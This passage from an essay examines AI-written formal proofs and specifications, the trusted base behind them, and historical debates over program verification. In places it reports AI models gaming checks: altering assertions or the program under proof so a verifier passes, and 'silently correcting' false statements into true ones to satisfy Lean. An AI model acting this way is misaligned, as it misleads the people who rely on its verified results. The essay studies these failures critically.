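The statements concern the compiled program, the instructions the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Working at this level makes the proofs long. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both report that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A reviewer has to read the test programs, the no-crash property and the models of the processor and Linux, but not the proofs themselves.

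An attempt to prove that a faulty program never crashes must fail, and the place where it fails can lead to the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. However, a proof about repaired code does not protect anyone still running the old version. Anthropic is releasing the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove.

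The conditions also exclude most users. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them alongside glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The environment assumptions are false for those people, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. They still benefit from the work, because a memory error in C code often occurs on every kind of processor, and the same repair often works on all of them.

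Leip's employer, the security firm Zellic, has begun to close this gap with a proof about a complete run of a program on x86 with glibc. The work is harder there. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor Zellic chose, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simpler library that Anthropic used. One assumption Leip lists is that the processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine. The theorem also still holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up. Readers might not expect that exception in a proof described as "end to end", so someone has to read the theorem's statement.

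### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A program can run smoothly and still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause a crash or anything else that automated tools can detect. The painkiller pump, for example, could deliver five times the ordered dose without crashing.

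Stronger theorems are possible when someone has specified the correct behavior. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the version of zlib inside Linux conforms to the published standard for the zlib format. The proof does not validate the standard itself, but many people have used that standard for years.

The programming language Python has no such standard. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) explains that Python is defined in practice by the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the language and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To compare the interpreter with CPython itself, Anthropic and Theorem ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, so about 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET describes these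 as known edge cases. If the formal description differed from CPython in the same way as the interpreter did, the proof could not have revealed these differences.

### Signal's encrypted messages

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system had verified the core cryptographic protections of the encrypted messaging app Signal. The system's AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean. As with the libraries, the proofs are about machine instructions, in this case for the ARM processors found in phones.

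The theorems cover much more than crashes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) lists four security properties:

- **Confidentiality:** outsiders cannot read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** outsiders cannot forge them.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become private again.

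DeepMind used two kinds of proof. A computational proof assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that particular pieces of cryptography are hard to break. The computational proofs covered all four properties against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof treats the cryptography as perfect, so an encrypted message reveals nothing to anyone without the key, but the attacker can still intercept, reorder and resend messages. This kind of proof can reveal flaws in how a protocol uses encryption, but not weaknesses in the encryption itself. DeepMind used a symbolic proof to show that the initial exchange of secrets between two users stays private even from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

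Published counts of the proof lines differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri give "over three million", Ganglani (2026) gives six million in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, and EconoTimes cites about 6.5 million from the research paper. The paper's figure is the best to use because it is the most specific and the others are compatible with it. "Over three million" may be an earlier count or may leave out part of the work.

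The more important number is the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the description of how the processor behaves. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer could read them in 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Reading 6.5 million lines at the same speed would take about 16 years. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

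Besides proving the theorems, DeepMind tested them by putting two old bugs back into copies of the program. In each case, the agents proved that the faulty copy violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is evidence that the theorems are not trivial, because a statement that holds whatever the program does would have held for the faulty copies too. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team already knew about both.

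The scope is narrower than the announcement's title suggests. DeepMind verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's code to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. Ganglani stresses that the result doesn't mean Signal has no bugs. The proofs also don't cover key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could work them out and read everything, and all the theorems would still be true.

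Requirements validation would also have to check whether the four properties cover what Signal's users need. They clearly cover part of it, but someone whose phone the police might seize while it is unlocked also needs old messages to disappear, and a person hiding from a violent partner may need the app to keep notifications off the lock screen. The theorems cover neither need, and only people who know how others use the app are likely to think of these needs.

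The work took four weeks. In a separate project called Signal Shot, Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the protocol and Signal's own source code.

### Are the definitions too hard to review?

Having less to read helps only if people can judge it well, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that this is difficult. When a tester reports a bug, another person can repeat the steps and see it. When a company announces a proof, outsiders don't need to review the proof itself, but they must review the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of these could undermine a claim about every possible input.

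Keles accepts that working with compiled programs removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base. But the trusted base still includes the models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers huge.

The effort that proofs used to take also provided some protection. The figures for the older projects below come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

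| Project | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler (2005) | 42,000 | about 3 person-years |
| seL4, an operating system kernel (2009) | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem's 239 tests (2026) | about 180 million | a few weeks |
| DeepMind's Signal program (2026) | about 6.5 million | four weeks |

The line counts are a poor guide to how much each project proved. The seL4 team showed that its kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is far more than showing that it never crashes. Researchers who had spent years on a proof had a reputation to lose if the theorem turned out to be trivial, and other experts reviewed their work and built on it. Keles points out that even these systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, but the number of people able to review it has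 not grown as much.

People don't have to trust the definitions to benefit from the bugs that AI finds along the way. The overflow in libexpat was a real fault whether or not Anthropic's model of Linux is accurate. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy functions from CPython into Lean, test the copies against the original and prove theorems about them. This produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary code. An error in a Lean copy might lead to a mistaken report, but the maintainers could find that out by running the example.

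Keles's objection therefore applies to claims about the remaining faults. It seems right there, though the difficulty varies. Leip notes that the work of modeling the processor only has to be done once, because every later proof can use the model. People can also test a model without reading all of it. Tolmach and Klaus suggest comparing the results of the model and the real program on the same inputs, which is how Anthropic and Theorem compared their interpreter with CPython. Such tests are never complete, but they cover far more cases than a tired reader would think of.

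The statement about each program is harder, since every new program needs its own. A no-crash property is short and nearly the same for every library, so someone would probably notice a mistake in it. Checking the Signal specifications takes a cryptographer. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats. Engineers can write down precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat, and Keles doubts that anyone could prove software like user interfaces correct as a whole. A theorem could establish that 1 mg per millilitre is the first value on the list in the pump's programming screen, but the danger was that nurses would accept that value without looking.

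Keles wants people to name the property that was proved and list what the proof depends on, rather than call software "formally verified." Anthropic and DeepMind both published such limitations. A list like this gives reviewers a place to start, but someone still has to compare each statement with what people need. Leaving that to the AI as well would be risky, because AI-written specifications often don't match what people meant.

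## Specifications written by AI

When AI writes a program, its specification and its proof, all three can be consistent and still be wrong, because a proof checker does not check whether the specification is right. The specifications for Signal were short enough for people to review, but a company that generates thousands of small programs is unlikely to review a specification for each one.

### A program that returns 0

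Most program specifications have a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs it may give. The precondition is therefore an environment assumption.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example of a postcondition that accepts any answer of 0 or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this postcondition, so the verifier accepts it, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. It takes two conditions together to rule out every wrong answer:

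| Postcondition | Answers allowed for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| The answer is at least 0 | 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| No number in the list is larger than the answer | 7, 8, 9 and so on |
| The answer is in the list | 5, 3 or 7 |
| The answer is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | 7 |

The "at least 0" version can also be too strict. For the list [−5, −3], it would reject the right answer, −3.

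To see how often verified programs have weak specifications, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier team's system, in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier, and the system then translates them into Python. They ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a postcondition that referred to a named specification. About 95% had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier checked little more than that they would finish running and contained no invalid operations.

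The 1.9% is poor evidence of how well the model can write specifications. The prompt, copied from the earlier team, contained an example with no postcondition, and the model probably imitated it. The check also rejects meaningful postconditions, such as "the result is twice the input", if they don't use a name from the separate specification file. It would accept a named specification that is always true. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's tests.

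Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose postcondition lacks such a reference. Even so, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. The researchers did not determine how often each was the cause.

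Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed a further set of checks that included tests of the specification itself, so a correct program often came with a flawed specification. The flaw may do no harm until somebody changes the program. If an AI later rewrites it to run faster and makes a mistake, the verifier may accept the faulty version.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, found similar problems in Java. They collected nearly 15,000 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most written by language models that are now old. About 23% had no postcondition, and in nearly 6% the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. Only 36% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model that cheated more directly, passing the verifier by altering the assertions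 it was supposed to prove.

### Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

A specification can also be useless because its assumptions are impossible. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that translate ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean in *FaithformBench*. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into correct steps. One step began with 3^*x* = 5 and concluded that 3^(*x*+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. They changed the 45 to 51, so a faithful translation would have been false.

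Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, produced this statement instead:

For every natural number *x*, if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51.

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. The statement is true because no number meets its condition, and a checker will accept a proof of it. When Kimina translated the correct version, with 45, it made *x* a real number, as it should have.

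The same thing can happen to Jackson's deduction of the need R from the environment assumptions E and the specification S. Suppose E included the assumptions that everyone clears the hospital doorway within five seconds and that some patients take eight. These assumptions contradict each other, so R would follow from E whatever S required, even if S let the door close immediately.

Cornish and colleagues call this error "silent correction", because a false step becomes a true statement without anyone being told. They tested eight models on 12,784 steps and their spoiled versions. All four models trained for translation made the error often, and those best at translating correct steps tended to make it most. A likely reason is that their training rewarded them for producing statements that Lean could prove. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made the error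 much less often.

The benchmark cannot detect every bad translation, because a model that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every spoiled one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

Lean's error messages can cause silent correction too. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the multiplication might be impossible, and Lean would reject the translation. The system then revised the translation until Lean accepted it, which repaired the student's mistake, even though the system was instructed to preserve the student's meaning. Experts judged the translations of 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithful to what the student had written, compared with 18 of 1,038 for correct steps.

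Engineers can search for impossible assumptions automatically. *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for Rust programs, adds a postcondition that is always false. If the verifier still accepts the program, something is wrong with the assumptions. Nobody has to say what the program is for, because impossible assumptions are wrong for any purpose. But the check would miss the fault in the postcondition "the answer is at least 0", because that fault is not in the assumptions.

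### Valid statements of the wrong thing

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often formal statements that Lean accepts as well-formed also keep the meaning of their source. They had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges that the meaning was right. (An earlier version of the paper gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

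Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points on average, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra translations because they did not preserve the original meaning. The messages helped the agent write valid Lean but could not show when a repair changed the meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools and one attempt per statement, yet GPT-5.2, now the judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each. The textbooks are public, so both models may have been trained on them.

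Software engineers face a similar problem when they ask AI to describe a program that already exists. The May 2026 SIGOPS article *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* presents SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe eleven real systems in TLA+, a notation for systems in which many things happen at once. The benchmark's developers had earlier asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines using a published method called Raft. Claude's description passed the syntax checks and ran, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the Raft paper and included very little about how Etcd itself works.

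SysMoBench tests for this by recording what the real program does and checking whether the description allows the same steps. In ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, the servers vote for a leader, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. A description by Claude Sonnet kept both votes, as textbook examples often do, so it could reach vote counts that never occur in the real system. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the real program and 41% on whether their descriptions had the required properties, such as safety.

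These scores are for language models without an agent's tools. According to SIGOPS, Specula, an agent that the same team is developing, now gets full marks for both conformance and properties on the benchmark's current tasks. AI therefore seems to be getting better at writing descriptions that are faithful as well as syntactically valid, at least where it can compare them with a running program. But an accurate description of Etcd includes any mistakes in Etcd, so somebody still has to decide which behaviour is intended.

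### Testing a specification with right and wrong answers

Engineers can test a specification before anyone writes the program. They give it examples of inputs and outputs and see whether it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, explain the method with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. It should return the first position where the number appears, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. A specification can go wrong in four ways, and each takes a different kind of test to expose:

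| Fault in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts the invalid list [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the right answer when 24 is missing from the list |
| The postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 |

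Agarwal and colleagues applied these tests to AI-written specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, but it would have scored 77% if the tests had contained only valid inputs and correct answers. Codex also often wrote correct programs for problems it had specified wrongly, solving 153 of the 187 such problems for which the researchers had suitable data.

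Wrong answers are useful in other work too. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 Dafny programs, reports that ordinary tests exposed most bad specifications but missed faults in four. Tests that should fail exposed those faults, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four specifications.

These tests depend on somebody knowing the right answers. In the Codeforces study, the answers came from the competition's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants invent to break each other's programs. Few software projects have thousands of people trying to break their code. An AI that misreads a task when writing the specification may repeat the misreading in its tests, just as it may in a program. A specification written from faulty tests would contain the same faults, so *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for conflicts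 between a programming task and its tests, hides the tests from the AI that writes the specification.

Misu and colleagues got their right answers by running an existing program for each task, which works only if that program does what people want. If engineers had taken test answers from the painkiller pump's software, the tests would have counted the fatal doses as correct. Recordings of a running system are also limited to what happened during the recording. In one SysMoBench run, the program never used a particular kind of lock, so the benchmark could not check that part of the description.

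### A second model as judge

A language model can compare a specification with the original request without test answers. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 (about a quarter) of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. A model from another company might do better, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models also share many errors.

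Zhang and colleagues had better results with two judges from different companies. The judges' verdicts on another system's translations matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. When the judges accepted a translation, the reviewers nearly always agreed.

Judges like these become less useful as the specifications improve. Suppose a judge makes the wrong decision on 10% of good specifications and 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 specifications are bad, it rejects 270 of those and 70 of the good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real faults. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones:

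9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%.

A person checking the rejections would then find 11 false alarms for every real fault. Something like this seems to have happened with the newer models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their well-formed statements, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those and classified only 4 as wrong. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, so the true number may be higher.

Even a perfect judge could not settle what an ambiguous request means. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would expect [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4], with both 2s removed. A second model that sees only the same words might usefully point out the ambiguity, but Lahiri argues that only the user can say which answer is right.

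### Asking people

People who know what they want from a system may not be able to tell whether a formal specification expresses it. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tried to validate a system's behaviour from formal rules about what it must do over time. The results suggested that such rules are not naturally readable, and that experts overestimate how readable they are.

Experts also miss faults in short specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated test with altered answers found the fault.

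One of the statements in Zhang and colleagues' study was that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean translation looked right but was false, because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity. Reviewers had to know the library as well as matrices to spot the fault. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

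People may do better with specifications in ordinary language. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for generating acceptance criteria, the conditions a feature must meet before its users accept it. Up to four language models propose criteria side by side, and a person chooses among them, edits them or asks for new ones. No criterion is final until that person submits it, and the system records each decision.

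Comparing proposals from different models could help people notice an assumption. For the hospital door, one model's proposal might keep the door open for five seconds, and another's until the doorway is clear. The difference might lead someone at the hospital to think of patients who move slowly. The prototype can also give the models examples from other projects, but Abbasi and colleagues warn that these examples don't establish what this project needs. They do not claim that the method makes criteria more accurate.

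Another approach is to ask people about particular cases. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a program, finds inputs for which the versions give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. If the program should find the elements that two lists have in common, TiCoder might ask whether [2, 2] is the correct answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. A user who says no rules out every version that keeps repeats, without reading any code. Lahiri summarises a small study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

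TiCoder prompts the user only about cases where the versions disagree. If engineers had used it on the painkiller pump, every version would probably have divided the dose by the concentration the nurse entered. The versions would have agreed on every input, so TiCoder would not have prompted the engineers to decide what should happen when the nurse enters the wrong concentration.

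## The dispute over whether validation requires understanding the design

People who think validation requires understanding the design hope that this understanding will lead engineers to notice possible dangers. An engineer reading the painkiller pump's program, for example, would have come to the line that divides the dose by the concentration the nurse entered, and might have wondered what happens when a nurse enters the wrong concentration. Opponents reply that the engineer might have read that line without asking the question, and that a trial with busy nurses could have revealed the danger to people who had never seen the program.

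Both sides can agree that somebody has to understand the need, the environment, the specification and the behaviour. They disagree about the inner workings.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

One argument for requiring design comprehension starts from the gaps in specifications:

1. No specification lists everything that people need from a product.
2. Tests and proofs look only for what somebody thought to specify.
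3. A person who understands the design can notice harmful features that nobody thought to rule out.
4. Some of those features would otherwise go unnoticed.

Therefore, validation requires a person who understands the design.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith illustrated the first premise with a contract for refrigerators that must stay between 3 and 6°C inside, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a refrigerator that weighed more than a ton or one that flung out projectiles whenever somebody opened the door. The contract can also be too strict, because a customer who put a running toaster inside could complain about the temperature. People fill such gaps with common sense, but Smith pointed out that computer programs lacked it.

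The premise about tests is too broad. A family trying out the refrigerator at home would notice the projectiles even though nobody had listed them as a fault, and wouldn't need to know what was launching them. The argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that some harmful features stay hidden in use but are visible in the design, as with the hospital door that closes faster when it receives a certain radio signal.

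Even then, the reader does not have to be a person. A language model today would probably flag a refrigerator that throws things as a fault. An engineer could use such a model to find the response to radio signals in the door's program, then confirm it by sending the signal, without understanding the rest of the program. Reading the design would have helped less with Thompson's tone detector, because its wiring diagram left out some of the effects that made it work.

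AI design tools also bring unwritten knowledge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a coding assistant picks up undocumented habits, some from experts and some out of date. A senior engineer can look up a style guide that the assistant cites, but not one of these habits. *Position* proposes that AI systems write down the reasoning behind such habits, with its evidence and limits, so that people can inspect it and record their approval. An engineer could then judge whether a stated habit is good, even if the system hadn't actually followed it.

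### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officials assessing the threat doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, it took the Canadian air marshal in command 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false.

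Smith used the incident to argue that a proof would not have helped:

1. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and engineers write both in terms of a model of the world.
2. Every model leaves things out.
3. The proof does not compare the model with the world.

Therefore, a program that engineers have proved correct may still fail to do what they intend.

Smith wanted computer scientists to use the term "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" for proofs that a program meets its specification. He gave the example of a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, it could answer 1 and 14. If the engineers then ruled out 1, it could answer −1 and −14. Both versions would meet their specifications but be useless. At Thule, the fault was in the designers' assumptions about the environment, which did not allow for echoes from the moon.

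Smith's argument rests on the third premise, which is true. He added that a simulation has the same limit, because engineers build it from the same kind of model. But his conclusion is about proofs. It supports a requirement to understand the design only if we add the premise that someone who understood the system would have seen what the model left out. The designers presumably did understand it, yet they did not account for the moon. The officials who doubted the warning relied on their knowledge of politics.

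Understanding the design might have helped a little. A radar measures distance by timing the echo, and an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, compared with less than 0.03 seconds for one from a missile 4,000 km away. An engineer who knew how the computer handled very late echoes might have predicted trouble, but only after thinking of something that could cause such echoes.

Smith applied the same limit to people, who also reason from incomplete models. He thought a person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear launch should worry us about as much as a computer, and suggested treaties to slow the weapons down. He also pointed out that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for some time where they need it, and that a proof is at best added insurance. In *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, Ladkin agrees that engineers learned of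 some subtle causes of failure only through experience. Short of a nuclear war, engineers could not get such experience with the missile defence system the United States was then planning. Smith did not suggest that anyone could make up for this by reading the system's ten million lines of code.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had been quarrelling about program proofs for six years by then. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had argued as follows:

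1. Mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, explaining it to one another and using the result.
2. Nobody will do this with a proof about a real program, because such proofs are extremely long and dull.

Therefore, proofs about programs cannot give anyone confidence in them.

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis cited a proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They also imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They did not believe this would ever happen with a real program, but they feared that if it did, programmers would trust the result too much and leave out safeguards. The designers of the programming language Euclid had already made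 no special provision for errors in running programs, because they expected people to verify every program written in it.

De Millo and colleagues (1979) were wrong about what machines would be able to do, as Claude's 180 million lines of proof show. Their argument depends on the premise that trust comes from reading, which was reasonable when only people could check a proof, but proof checkers now do that work. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving and programming are social activities but see no conflict with formal verification, which they think should make collaboration easier. Leslie Lamport, in a *Letter to the Editor* replying to the 1979 paper, thought it had presented the choice as one between sensible engineers who ignore verification and verification's most naive supporters.

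Another of their objections has held up better. A proof that a program matches its specification is worth much less if somebody adjusted each to fit the other. The same is true when one AI system writes both the program and the specification.

De Millo and colleagues, however, did not ask that anyone understand the design. They described numerical programs that engineers used to build aircraft and drill oil wells although nobody knew why the programs worked. One method, Reverse Cuthill–McKee, did better than the original Cuthill–McKee method for years before anyone could explain why, and De Millo and colleagues saw nothing wrong with using it in the meantime.

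Their paper led to a fall in funding for program verification and to students being discouraged from entering the field, according to notes from a later debate, on the blog Computational Complexity (2021).

The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the dispute in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee the physical effects of a program running on a machine. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter in reply, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer's argument depends on the demand for such a guarantee. Without it, his point is that every proof has a trusted base that includes the hardware, which people who work on verification now state openly. Understanding a program doesn't guarantee its physical effects either, since the chip can still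 fail.

### Changing a program safely

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, was more concerned with what happens after a program goes into use. His *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a group of programmers who wanted to extend another group's compiler. They had the program, full documentation and the original group's advice, but several of their proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and would have added patches that ruined the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure ineffective.

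Naur concluded that the original group had knowledge that they could not put into documents. He called it a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Somebody who has a theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change it. His argument is:

1. A program in use has to change as the world around it changes.
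2. Only people who hold its theory can change it well.
3. Documents alone cannot pass the theory on.

Therefore, a program stays in good condition only while people who hold its theory look after it.

This argument is about changing a program, not validating one that stays the same. Naur accepted that a "dead" program, whose team has broken up, may keep producing useful results. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building*, a programmer's notes on Naur's paper, adds that people can use a software library without any model of how it works if they don't have to maintain it.

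The questionable premise is that only people who hold the theory can make good changes. Naur supported it with the compiler and one other case, a 200,000-line monitoring system whose faults only its long-standing programmers could easily diagnose. The premise is plausible for programs that people edit by hand. But when NASA moved the ST5 satellites to a lower orbit, the engineers changed the scoring rule and evolved a new antenna instead of editing the old one. Naur also recommended that a new team discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which takes much less effort if a machine does the work.

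If nobody knows how a new design differs internally from the one it replaces, the engineers may have to repeat all the old tests.

### Answering for a product

Some people want design comprehension for a reason unrelated to finding faults:

1. Somebody has to answer for the harm that a product does.
2. People cannot answer for a product unless they understand how it works.

Therefore, somebody has to understand how a product works before others use it.

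Smith's discussion of soldiers gives some support to the view that validation requires understanding the design. An army can court-martial a soldier who commits an atrocity, even under strict orders, because it expects soldiers to use judgement when an order is wrong. Someone who approves a product merely because it passed a list of checks might similarly seem to be following orders.

The second premise is too strong, though. A hospital manager can answer for a lift without being able to read its control program. The manager needs to know what the tests covered and how much weight the lift can carry, and must be able to shut it down. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues more generally that accountability requires understanding suited to the responsibility, access to the evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. It warns that people given responsibility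 without enough control can become what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. An engineer who has to sign for an unexplained controller, with no power to reject it, would be in that position. Ignorance does not always excuse an organisation, because it may have had a duty to find out.

The argument that validation requires understanding the design is more persuasive after an accident. Injured patients will want to know what went wrong, and a manufacturer that cannot explain the failure will struggle to convince them that it has fixed the fault. A government could reasonably require manufacturers to understand their designs for that reason alone. But the purpose of that rule would be accountability, since a product can serve its users well even if nobody can explain how it works.

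### Treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine provides an argument for the other side, which bioethicists have used to defend AI systems that cannot explain their advice:

1. Doctors rightly use some treatments whose workings nobody knows, once trials have shown that they help.
2. Such a trial is a form of validation.
3. Engineers can try out a machine-generated design in the same way.

Therefore, engineers can validate a design that nobody understands.

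Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and still aren't sure why it works. But some treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers also had reason to expect that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In the trial, the people who took them had more cancer and a higher death rate, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

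The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the comparison between drugs and machines. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies from it, doctors can be 95% confident that it kills fewer than one patient in 1,000. That may be enough for a drug that treats a serious disease, but it is far from enough for an airliner's flight controls. A drug also stays the same from one patient to the next, while software can change with each update. Programmers know that a tiny change can wreck a large program. De Millo and colleagues compared this to a story in which a time traveller crushes a butterfly and returns to a different world. A software update may therefore need something like a new drug trial.

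In another medical example, reading the design revealed a danger that tests on past records would have missed. A computer model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die gave those with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered those patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

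Defenders of unexplained systems reply that the prediction was right for one use and wrong for another. It described patients' risk of death under the environment assumption that they received the usual care. Deciding who should receive that care is a different use and needs its own trial. A careful person could have seen this without reading the model, by asking where the data came from. In practice, though, reading a model made the problem obvious.

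*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of this debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### A proof in place of a reviewer

Kleppmann would rather have a proof than have people review AI-written code:

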